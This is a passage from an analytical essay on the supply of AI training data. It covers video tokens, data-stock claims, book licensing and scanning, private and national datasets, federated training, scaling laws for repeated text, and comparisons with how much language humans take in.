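| An image is worth 3 tokens of text | 3 | 26T |
| An image is worth 30 tokens of text | 30 | 260T |
| Hwang and colleagues' encoding | 115 | 1,000T |
| Tong and colleagues' pixel encoding | 256 | 2,300T |
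| 576 tokens a frame, 24 frames a second | 13,800 | 120,000T |

The same videos come to anywhere from 26T to 120,000T tokens. Most of the extra tokens at the high end are redundant, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The low end may be closer to what a language model can use. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that most of the useful information in video could be in the speech, which amounts to no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second.

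People can easily make more video, which gives it one clear advantage over text. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if every one recorded for a year, they would produce 2×10^17 seconds of video, more than 20,000 times what YouTube holds now.

### What models learn from video

Whether video can make up for a shortage of text depends on how much a model's learning from video carries over to other tasks. Hwang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 7 million YouTube clips without captions or other text. The model learned to predict each visual token in a clip from the ones before it, much as it had earlier learned to predict words. The researchers then trained this model and a copy without the video training on the same images with questions and answers, so that both could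 take tests about pictures.

The model that had seen video averaged 52.6% on four video tests, compared with 49.7% for the model that had not. On ten tests with still images, it averaged 53.8% against 48.7%. Some of the largest gains were on charts and scanned documents, which have little to do with movement, so the benefit may have come from practice with visual tokens of any kind. Hwang and colleagues say they would have to repeat the training with the frames shuffled to find out whether the order of events mattered.

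There was little sign that training on video improved the model's language. It averaged 48.9% on 14 text tests with video and 48.0% without, both below the original model's 51.4%. Training on images had damaged the model's mathematics and reasoning, and training on video seems at most to have limited the damage. Even that is uncertain, because two training runs from the same starting point differed by 11.7 points on one reasoning test.

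Nearly all of the improvement on images and video also came early, in the first 30% of training, which covered about 47,000 hours of video. YouTube holds about 50,000 times as much. A larger model or a better method might keep learning for longer, but a lack of available video did not limit the gains in this experiment.

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained models from scratch, one on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted ordinary web text about as well as the first, perhaps slightly better, but was slightly worse at predicting a private collection of notes. So video did not interfere with learning language. But if video tokens were as useful for language as text tokens, the second model should have been clearly better, because by the Hoffmann formula, doubling the text to 1,040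 billion tokens would have lowered the loss by about 0.04.

Video helped much more with predicting physical scenes. In one test, a model receives four frames from a moving robot's camera and a command such as a turn, and predicts what the camera will see next. A planning program uses these predictions to choose a route. Models trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than models trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. Text and captioned images also helped, but less than video. In another experiment with a fixed budget of 200 billion tokens, performance was competitive when navigation made up only 1% of the data.

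An earlier Meta model, described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), shows the same pattern with a real robot arm. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. The model identified actions in short clips with 77.3% accuracy on a standard test of motion. On a harder test, predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, its top five guesses included the right answer 39.7% of the time.

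The researchers then trained a version of the model on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system searches for movements whose predicted result resembles it. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, without any training data from those laboratories. There was about 16,000 times as much internet video as robot video, so most of what the model learned about moving objects must have come from the internet video. Picking up and placing objects is a basic skill, though, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work on harder tasks.

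Given these results, it is misleading to add video's 1,350T tokens to a stock of text. There is plenty of video for training a model to understand images or control a robot, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect silent video to make up for a shortage of mathematics or good prose.

### The 180-zettabyte claim

People who argue about running out of data often cite a far larger number. Trask and Strahm put the world's digitized data at 180 to 200 zettabytes in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a September 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. They say this is over a million times more data than developers used to train today's leading models, and conclude that the problem is access to data rather than scarcity. OpenMined, the nonprofit Trask founded, also uses the 180-zettabyte figure.

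The ratio is inconsistent. The largest training set in the essay is 180 terabytes, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and 180 zettabytes is a billion times that. OpenMined says AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, which would allow a ratio as low as ten thousand to one, although that figure also counts data for testing and running models. A more serious problem is what the zettabytes measure.

The number closely matches a forecast by the market research company IDC. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a white paper sponsored by the hard-drive maker Seagate, predicted that people and machines would create, capture or copy 175 zettabytes of data in 2025. The researchers listed more than 70 kinds of devices, including surveillance cameras, medical scanners, televisions, video games, petrol pumps and vending machines, and estimated how much data each handles. They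 expected connected devices such as sensors to produce more than 90 of the 175 zettabytes. The definition in IDC (2025) also includes data that people consume, so the same film can count many times.

Very little of this data lasts. IDC estimated that people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and kept less than 2% of it into 2021. The world's storage could hold only 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, according to RCPmag's *IDC* (2021). Reinsel and colleagues predicted that companies would have 13.6 zettabytes of storage in 2025, over 80% of the world total, which implies a total below 17 zettabytes. Trask and Strahm also link to a forecast that the world would store 200 zettabytes by 2025. That is more than ten times the total implied by the first forecast, and they do not explain why the higher figure should be right.

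Even 17 zettabytes is nearly 100 million times the size of Behemoth's training set. But a comparison in bytes is a poor guide to how much a model could learn. At 4 bytes a token, 180 zettabytes of text would hold 4.5×10^22 tokens. Educating Silicon estimates that everyone who has ever lived has spoken about 8×10^18 tokens in total, less than 1/5,000 as many. The blog's estimate for all existing text, public and private, is about 2,000T tokens, which would fit into 8 million gigabytes, or about one part in 22 million of the 180 zettabytes.

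Nearly everything else is video, sound, images and machine readings, whose size depends heavily on the equipment. Reinsel and colleagues estimate that a self-driving car can create more than 3 terabytes of data an hour, most of it from cameras. At that rate, one car would match Behemoth's training set in 60 hours. They also quote a hospital executive as saying that an MRI scan of a head has gone from 2,000 images to over 20,000. Doctors may learn more from the newer scan, but hardly ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues note that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes a year, which at face value is a thousand times their estimates for text and video. They left this data out of their forecast because so much of it is repetition and noise.

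Trask and Strahm have a better argument that does not depend on the zettabyte figures. Hospitals, banks and factories rely on their records, so they have a reason to keep them accurate, and even a small part of this material could be valuable for training specialised systems. That is plausible, but the size of a hospital's archive does not show how valuable its records would be. Measuring that would require training models with and without such records and comparing the results.

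### How much time a larger stock would buy

Suppose developers could use much more data, and that it was as good as the text they already have. How long it would last depends on the growth in demand. The rate of 2.4 times a year that Villalobos and colleagues estimate is 0.38 orders of magnitude, so the extra time is

extra years = log₁₀(new stock ÷ old stock) ÷ 0.38

Ten times as much data is one order of magnitude, so it lasts about 2.6 years if training sets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows other cases, and the results if training sets grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year, the highest rate suggested by the disclosed datasets since Llama 3.

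| Increase in usable data | Extra years at 2.4 times a year | Extra years at 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 15 |
| 1 million times | 16 | 29 |

Adding all the world's books to the roughly 100T tokens of good web text would increase the total by about 20%, enough for two or three months of growth at the faster rate. If developers could keep 20% of email and chat text, as they might with web pages, they would have another 370T tokens, enough for about 1.8 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate a similar gain, about a year and a half, from closed platforms and messages together. They think the real gain would be smaller, partly because the text is probably of lower quality.

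The bottom row shows that Trask and Strahm's million-fold increase in data would be a large gain if the data were useful text. Developers would still need a trillion times as much computing power to train on it under the compute-optimal rule.

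## Can developers obtain the data that crawlers cannot reach?

Most text outside web crawls belongs to people or companies that have not agreed to let a developer train on it. Some owners have agreed for a fee, and developers have also bought printed books and paid specialists to write. These methods have produced good text, but in small amounts. None has given developers access to email, private messages or company files, which hold far more.

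### Why private data stays private

Privacy law is one obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, so permission to deliver someone's email does not cover training a model on it. Deleting names only partly helps, because the content of a message can identify its writer and models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. Users may also object to training that the law would allow. In August 2023, customers of the video-call company Zoom noticed that its new terms seemed to let it train AI on their calls. The company ruled this out within days.

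Copyright can be an obstacle even when the text is not personal. A report's copyright normally belongs to its author or the author's employer, so a company that only stores the file may have no right to license it.

The data also has many owners. Trask and Strahm count more than 360 million companies in the world, and a developer that wants the maintenance records of a thousand factories may need a thousand contracts. A few platforms hold a lot of text, but they have their own plans for it. In China, the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share data with outside developers, according to Stan.

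Owners often gain more by keeping data than by selling it. Trask and Strahm point out that a seller of data sells a copy, which the buyer can then use to compete with the seller. The same records might help to train a model, design a drug or plan a supply chain, so a price that reflects one use will not make up for losing control of the others. A bank that sells its loan files, for example, may be helping to train a model that will do the bank's work for its rivals.

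### Websites that turn crawlers away

Some public text is becoming harder to collect too. A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit. A crawler can ignore the file, but doing so is legally riskier if the site's terms of service also forbid crawling.

In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 websites that supply popular training sets. One of these sets was C4, a filtered copy of part of Common Crawl. Robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4, but 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions were less than a year old. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These figures are probably higher now, because Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites,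 began blocking AI crawlers by default for new sites in July 2025.

These restrictions reduce the quality and freshness of the supply more than its size. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, losing 28% of the usable text would make developers run out four or five months sooner, and losing 45% would make them run out about eight months sooner. Older crawls still exist, and Microsoft built its large collection without the sites that block crawlers. Developers mainly lose new material from news sites and forums.

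### Licences with publishers and platforms

Websites that block crawlers can also sell developers access to their content. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal valued a five-year agreement between OpenAI and the newspaper publisher News Corp at more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's products.

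Prices for books vary widely. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. An executive at the technical publisher Packt said that AI companies were offering about $10 a book for a permanent licence and called such offers economically unattractive, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade article about the used-book market.

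A book of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens takes 8.3 million books. They would cost $83 million at the lower price and $42 billion at the higher one. Neither price is an average, but the range helps explain why developers looked for ways to get books without a licence.

### Buying and scanning printed books

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from three online collections in 2021 and 2022, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent a few emails to large publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Its contractors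 cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

TMTPost puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars over a year, which suggests about $10 a book. Packt's executive said companies offered about the same for a licence, but authors and publishers earn nothing from used copies. At $10 each, copies of all 180 million titles ever published would cost $1.8 billion before scanning. A large developer could afford that, but many titles have no copies for sale.

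Three authors sued Anthropic over its copying. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses, because it was "exceedingly transformative". He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one without adding to the number of copies or passing them on, but he did not extend this finding to the pirated library.

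Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The ruling made buying and scanning books look much safer than piracy, but it came from a single trial court. Other US courts may disagree, and other countries have different rules. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so the judge did not decide how such copying would affect the result.

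Booksellers began to notice unusual orders the following year. The Wall Street Journal article *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* describes buyers with names such as Red Sparrow Project who ordered sometimes hundreds of books at once on unrelated subjects and never haggled. They strongly preferred books with an ISBN, a number that identifies the edition and would let a developer check whether it already had the book. One dealer sold them *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy*. Demand for such obscure titles suggests that the buyers already had the popular ones.

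In *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, Maiberg (2026) followed one of these orders. A seller hid a tracking device in a shipment of about 1,000 books, which ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Amazon said only that it buys books to help develop and improve its products and services. A worker interviewed in Maiberg's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026) described colleagues checking barcodes for duplicates, cutting off spines and scanning the pages. The books included new ones, library discards and whole pallets in Japanese. There is strong evidence that Amazon scans books in bulk, and it is likely, though only inferred, that it trains models on them.

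Other cases are less certain. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'*, reports that a company called 2077AI asked a bookseller for 3,001 mostly academic titles and the cost of shipping them to China. The company did not explain what it wanted the books for. The book database ISBNdb advertised bulk purchases of up to a million books for AI developers, but later said it had never launched the service.

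Even a large book-scanning programme adds little to the total amount of training data. One contractor's proposal to Anthropic was to scan 500,000 to 2 million books in six months, according to TMTPost. Two million books contain about 0.24 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data for MAI-Thinking-1. Books are valuable because they are long and edited, and because those printed before 2022 contain no chatbot text.

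### Paying experts to write

Developers can pay people to create material that does not yet exist. Specialist vendors hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to write problems, worked answers and standards for grading a model's attempts. Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* (2026) estimates that developers already pay data vendors about $7 billion a year. One of the largest vendors, Mercor, is three years old and has a rumoured revenue of $2 billion and a few million experts under contract. These figures come from Depue alone.

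This money cannot buy text on the scale of the web. If the whole $7 billion went to experts who charged $100 an hour and typed 40 words a minute without pausing, they would produce about 0.22T tokens a year, or roughly two million books. Expert work makes more sense for reinforcement learning, where a model can attempt the same problem many times, so one good problem can provide a lot of training.

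### China's national datasets

China's government is trying to organise the supply of data across whole industries. In June 2026 its National Data Administration issued a plan to build AI training datasets in 19 sectors, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing, and in five newer areas such as robotics and self-driving vehicles. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) gives the goal for the end of 2028 as "a range of" datasets that have proved useful in practice, but gives no target number.

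Hoffman (2026) describes the system in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Data stays with the organisations that hold it, and a national platform provides a searchable list of what exists. State-supervised exchanges handle sales and record who bought what. The official standard for a high-quality dataset covers both accuracy and political content, and one criterion is a "correct" viewpoint.

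China had more than 116,000 such datasets holding over 960 petabytes by the first quarter of 2026, according to China Securities Journal's *National Data Administration* (2026). In bytes, that is about 5,000 times the size of Llama 4 Behemoth's training set, but as with the zettabyte figures, much of the data is probably images, video and sensor readings. The national platform had released only 1,350 datasets by the end of May, about 1% of the total.

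Datasets drawn from companies' internal systems carry the plan's highest sensitivity rating, and they are also the hardest for developers to get elsewhere. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) found the final version weaker than the April draft and suggested that officials were struggling with intellectual property. A government can tell state-owned firms to prepare their records, but private companies still have reasons to keep their best data to themselves.

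### Will a lack of data limit automation?

Depue argues that the shortage will determine how fast AI can take over economic work. In this account, the internet was a huge, one-time supply of text that people had built up for other reasons. Models do well on subjects it covers thoroughly, such as software, and poorly on those it doesn't. Much of what an accountant or a factory manager knows is missing because nobody wrote it down or because it never left the company. A more efficient learning method can get more out of existing data, but it cannot recover facts that the data does not contain.

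Depue concludes that developers will have to collect this knowledge deliberately and will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. The market would have to nearly double every year for four years to reach that figure from $7 billion. Depue expects the last pieces of data to be worth the most, since a system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to do the rest. Depue's suggestions include buying companies for their data and persuading others to stop deleting their records.

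Depue has worked at OpenAI and recommends data vendors as an investment, but doesn't say whether he owns shares in any. This is a reason for caution about the spending forecast, since little evidence supports it beyond the market's current growth.

The claim about coverage has better support, such as Microsoft's finding that scientific text helped a model with physics while general web text barely did. Missing data could explain why models are better at programming than at law, but so could the difficulty of checking legal work. A computer can test a program in seconds, while nobody can check legal advice as quickly or easily. If that is the main problem, more legal documents will help less than Depue expects.

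A reader's reply below the essay accepts that private knowledge is valuable but argues that the more valuable it becomes, the less willing companies will be to share it with AI developers. The reader expects many large companies to insist on contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data, and proposes a model that continues learning after a company installs it. The model would learn the company's methods as it worked, and what it learned would stay within the company.

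This would avoid most of the problems of ownership and incentives, and it might also capture knowledge that nobody has written down, because the model could watch people work and ask them questions. But it depends on models that can learn reliably from a few examples, as a new employee does. Depue responds that progress on learning from less data is slow and unpredictable, while buying data works today. Another reader notes that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after one electric shock, so the need for enormous datasets may come from the way current models work. Developers may still be far from building models that learn that quickly.

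If the reader is right, data held by companies would still limit automation, but mainly because of how quickly a model can learn inside each company. A developer would not need to buy all of that data, and spending on data could be well below $100 billion.

### Using data without handing it over

Federated training is an existing method that leaves data with its owners. A central server sends each owner a copy of the model. The owner trains it on local data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the owners' changes, updates the model and starts another round. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so developers may add random noise to hide individual records, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

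Google has used federated training for years to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards. It works with very large numbers of real users, but the models have only a few million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical large language model. Also, once the server has averaged everyone's changes, a data owner cannot easily withdraw a contribution or charge for its use.

Trask and Strahm propose attribution-based control to fix this. Data owners would decide which of a model's answers their data may support, and users would decide which sources contribute to the answers they receive. Owners could then charge for each use, which would give them a reason to share their data.

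For this to work, the system has to keep the influence of each source separate. One way is to leave documents in the owner's database and have the model look them up as needed. Trask and Strahm cite two systems of this kind, RETRO and ATLAS, that matched GPT-3's performance with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. Another way is to divide the model into parts and train each on one owner's data. Owners could train these parts in secure enclaves, sections of a chip that hide data even from the company operating the machine.

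The most relevant test so far is FlexOlmo, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each data owner starts with the same public model and trains an additional part on private data, while the public part stays fixed so that everyone's additions fit together. The owner shares the new part but not the data, and can later have that part removed. In tests of versions with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, adding the private parts improved average scores by 41% over the public model alone. The researchers used datasets chosen to resemble private ones, and no hospital or bank took part, so the experiment shows that the training method works but not that owners would agree to use it.

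Trask and Strahm go further and call attribution-based control "an achievable present reality", with overhead similar to that of ordinary web encryption. That overhead is plausible for secure enclaves, which run normal calculations on protected hardware, but much less so for homomorphic encryption, another technique on their list, which calculates directly on encrypted data and has typically been thousands of times slower. They acknowledge that engineers have developed the components separately and still have to combine them, so they want the US government to fund a programme modelled on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

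## How far does repeating the same text go?

A developer who cannot get more text can train on the same text again. Researchers call training data-constrained when computing power is plentiful but fresh text is scarce, and they call each full pass through the text an epoch. Epoch AI already includes repetition in its estimate of the effective stock, treating it as equivalent to having two to five times as much text.

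Repeating the same text risks overfitting. On the first pass, a model predicts text it has never seen, so it can only improve by learning general patterns. After several passes, it can also improve by memorising particular passages, which doesn't help with new text. Researchers check for this by measuring the loss on text they kept out of training. When a model overfits, its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on the unseen text levels off and then rises.

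### The 2023 formula for repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much training on repeated tokens helps. In one comparison of two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one trained on 178 billion different tokens, and the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens, for the same total. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

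From such runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes mean three repeats, so the formula gives

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7U

Four passes over 1T tokens are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7T fresh tokens. Each further pass adds about 6% less than the one before.

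| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

Going from 40 passes to 100 takes two and a half times as much computing power but adds only 7% to the effective data. No number of passes can raise the effective data above 16 times the distinct text. Epoch AI allows for repetition multiplying the effective data by two to five, which corresponds to between two and six passes.

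In this formula, an extra pass always helps at least a little, so the formula cannot describe overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this limitation. Some of their models, including ones trained for 44 passes, began to get worse partway through training, and the formula underestimated their final loss.

### Making memorisation harder

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With ordinary settings, a model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million, even when each made its own best number of passes.

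The remedy is stronger regularisation, which means changing the training so that the model memorises less. Most developers regularise with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A pattern that occurs throughout the text keeps pushing the relevant parameters back up, while the traces of a single passage tend to fade before the model sees it again.

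The usual strength of weight decay is 0.1, a value many developers copied from GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that their two largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones. Extrapolating the fitted curve to an infinitely large model gives a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result with ordinary settings. The 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained did as well as ordinary training would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

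### Training several models on the same text

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement from ensembles. They trained several models, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, then averaged their predictions. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the next word, such as the topic of the paragraph and the grammar of the sentence. A single model tends to rely on whichever clue it learns first, while separately trained models may learn different ones, and averaging combines them. The best settings for large ensembles fit this explanation. Their members made more passes over the data, with less weight decay, than was best for a model used alone, so each one overfitted more.

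An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The best single model without distillation had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32, and the new model 3.36, so the new model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of its size. The generated text reflects what all eight models learned, so the new model can pick up patterns that it would probably have missed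 on its own.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to push the model away from its current solution. Each time, they then lowered the rate so that the model settled into a new solution, and saved a copy. After a warm-up period, each new copy also learned to match the predictions of the one before it.

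This method needed about 56 passes to match an ensemble of eight separately trained models that had made 256 passes between them. After 960 passes, it performed as well as a fairly ordinary training recipe would with 12.9 times as much text. That figure comes from Slowrun, a benchmark that limits the text to 100 million tokens but doesn't limit computing power. The ensemble had already reached about 10 times, so the new techniques improved on it by less than a third.

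### Why the older scaling formulas fail

The Hoffmann formula adds together two separate penalties, one for too few parameters and one for too little text. Because they are separate, the formula predicts that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, showed that this is wrong when models make many passes over limited text. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of distinct text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. Larger models gained more from additional distinct text. A small model has too little capacity to absorb all of even the smallest dataset, so a bigger one doesn't help it much.

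Their replacement, SoftQ, puts both shortages inside the same bracket:

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens, and E is the unpredictability of language. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. If the model is much too small, the first term in the bracket dominates and adding text barely changes the loss. If the text is much too short, the second term dominates and adding parameters barely changes the loss. The constant ρ controls how sharp the transition between these two cases is.

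Xu and colleagues fitted the competing formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the results of the runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Hoffmann formula and 0.033 for the 2023 repetition formula.

SoftQ assumes that developers can afford the best number of passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, considered a developer with a fixed amount of computing power, who has to choose between a larger model and more passes. They count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

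P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. In their most detailed version, each extra pass does more damage than the last.

This reverses the advice from 2023, when Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes. For 500 million tokens and 2×10^19 operations, the 2023 formula gives a 950-million-parameter model and seven passes, while the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and measured their perplexity, another way to express the loss, where lower is better. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3. They traced the earlier advice to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's experiments, which fitted their own runs poorly even without repetition. Once those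 constants are refitted, the two analyses agree.

Lovelace and colleagues also confirmed the value of strong weight decay, which cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. But in runs that made only one pass through the data, models with strong weight decay did worse at every level of computing power.

Xu and colleagues found that hiding part of the input helps even after weight decay is well tuned. Their model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with randomly chosen tokens masked, and predicts the next token in both cases. Masking makes it harder to recognise a memorised passage from a few details, so the model has to rely on broader patterns. It lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317, but the smallest model's by only 0.006. The researchers estimate that masking helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much distinct text.

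The improvements on standard tests are less convincing. The largest gain was from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions on which guessing would score 50%.

### Can leading models use these methods?

All of these experiments are tiny by current standards. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion distinct tokens, while Microsoft's training run for MAI-Thinking-1 used 30T tokens, nearly 20,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' results at four dataset sizes suggest that the gain stays about the same as the amount of text increases, but they warn that these fits are noisy. If a fivefold gain applied to the whole effective stock, it would postpone exhaustion by just under two years at the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Masking alone would add less than four months.

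Computing power is a more immediate obstacle. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token, while today's leading models train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per active parameter. Matching Kim and colleagues' ratio with 30T distinct tokens would take a model with 210 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes would take about 3×10^29 operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. That is some 30,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took, and more than developers can yet afford.

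Developers can repeat only the scarce parts of a dataset, and many already do. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs at Apple in which a small amount of German, mathematics or other specialised text was repeated while the rest of the mixture stayed fresh. The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, because the fresh text slowed overfitting. By comparison, Microsoft went through its mathematics text only 5.3 times. But the best number fell as models grew, and the largest model in the study had 805 million parameters, so a leading model may tolerate fewer passes.

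Sedova and colleagues also found that loosening the quality filter can work better than repeating the same text more times. When they trained on only the top 1% of web pages by quality, plus unfiltered text, the best loss after 30 billion tokens was 2.80. With pages from the 90th to 99th percentiles, it was 2.33.

In the test closest to current practice, Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematics, repeating the text several times. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained with standard settings on 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from better settings, since one copy trained on the 4 billion tokens scored 30.6% with standard settings and 35.8% with smaller batches and repetition.

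Developers could also spend the computing power on generating new documents, as in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). But some artificial data helps less than repeating real text. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, and then on 100 million tokens of real text. Using the same total computing power, extra passes over the real text gave a lower loss.

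### The comparison with human learners

People learn language from far less text than models do. Educating Silicon estimates that a person hears about 5 million words a year, and that someone who reads a book a week takes in up to 5 million more. That adds up to 100 to 200 million words by age 20. The midpoint, 150 million words, is about 200 million tokens, and Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times as large.

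So it is possible to learn a language and reason well in it from about as much text as Kim and colleagues used. Current training methods fall far short of this. After 960 passes over 100 million tokens, Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble answered 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25%. Even if the ensemble's 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency applied in full to Llama 3, the model would need about 1.2T tokens, nearly 6,000 times what a person gets.

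It is harder to say how much of this gap better training on text could close, because people don't learn from text alone. A child who hears the word "cup" can usually see one, pick it up and ask for it. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard at home. A 124-million-parameter model trained on 2.8 million tokens from 20 families picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for models trained on one family's transcripts. On tests of everyday knowledge and the properties of things, it scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The transcripts may lack information that children get from their surroundings, but they also contain less speech than a child hears in a year.

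Researchers are trying to find out how much better models can learn from the amount of language a person encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) describe in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training data. The larger limit is roughly what a child takes in by age 12, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025). That study used the challenge's datasets and found that models learned language better when their memory of recent words faded, as it does in people. Changing the model, as well as how it is trained, may therefore help.

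The comparison also leaves out how much more models know than people do. No 20-year-old can answer detailed questions about medicine, tax law and dozens of programming languages. A model that learned as efficiently as a person might need far fewer examples to acquire a skill, but it would still need a source for all the facts it knows.

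## Can AI-written text stand in for human text?

Training on the same text again helps less with each pass. A developer can instead have a model rewrite the text, keeping the facts but changing the wording and layout. Researchers call this rephrasing, and it has become a standard way to make synthetic text for pretraining. In most experiments, a mixture of human and rephrased text trains a better model than human text alone, but rephrased text on its own is less reliable.

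### How rephrasing works

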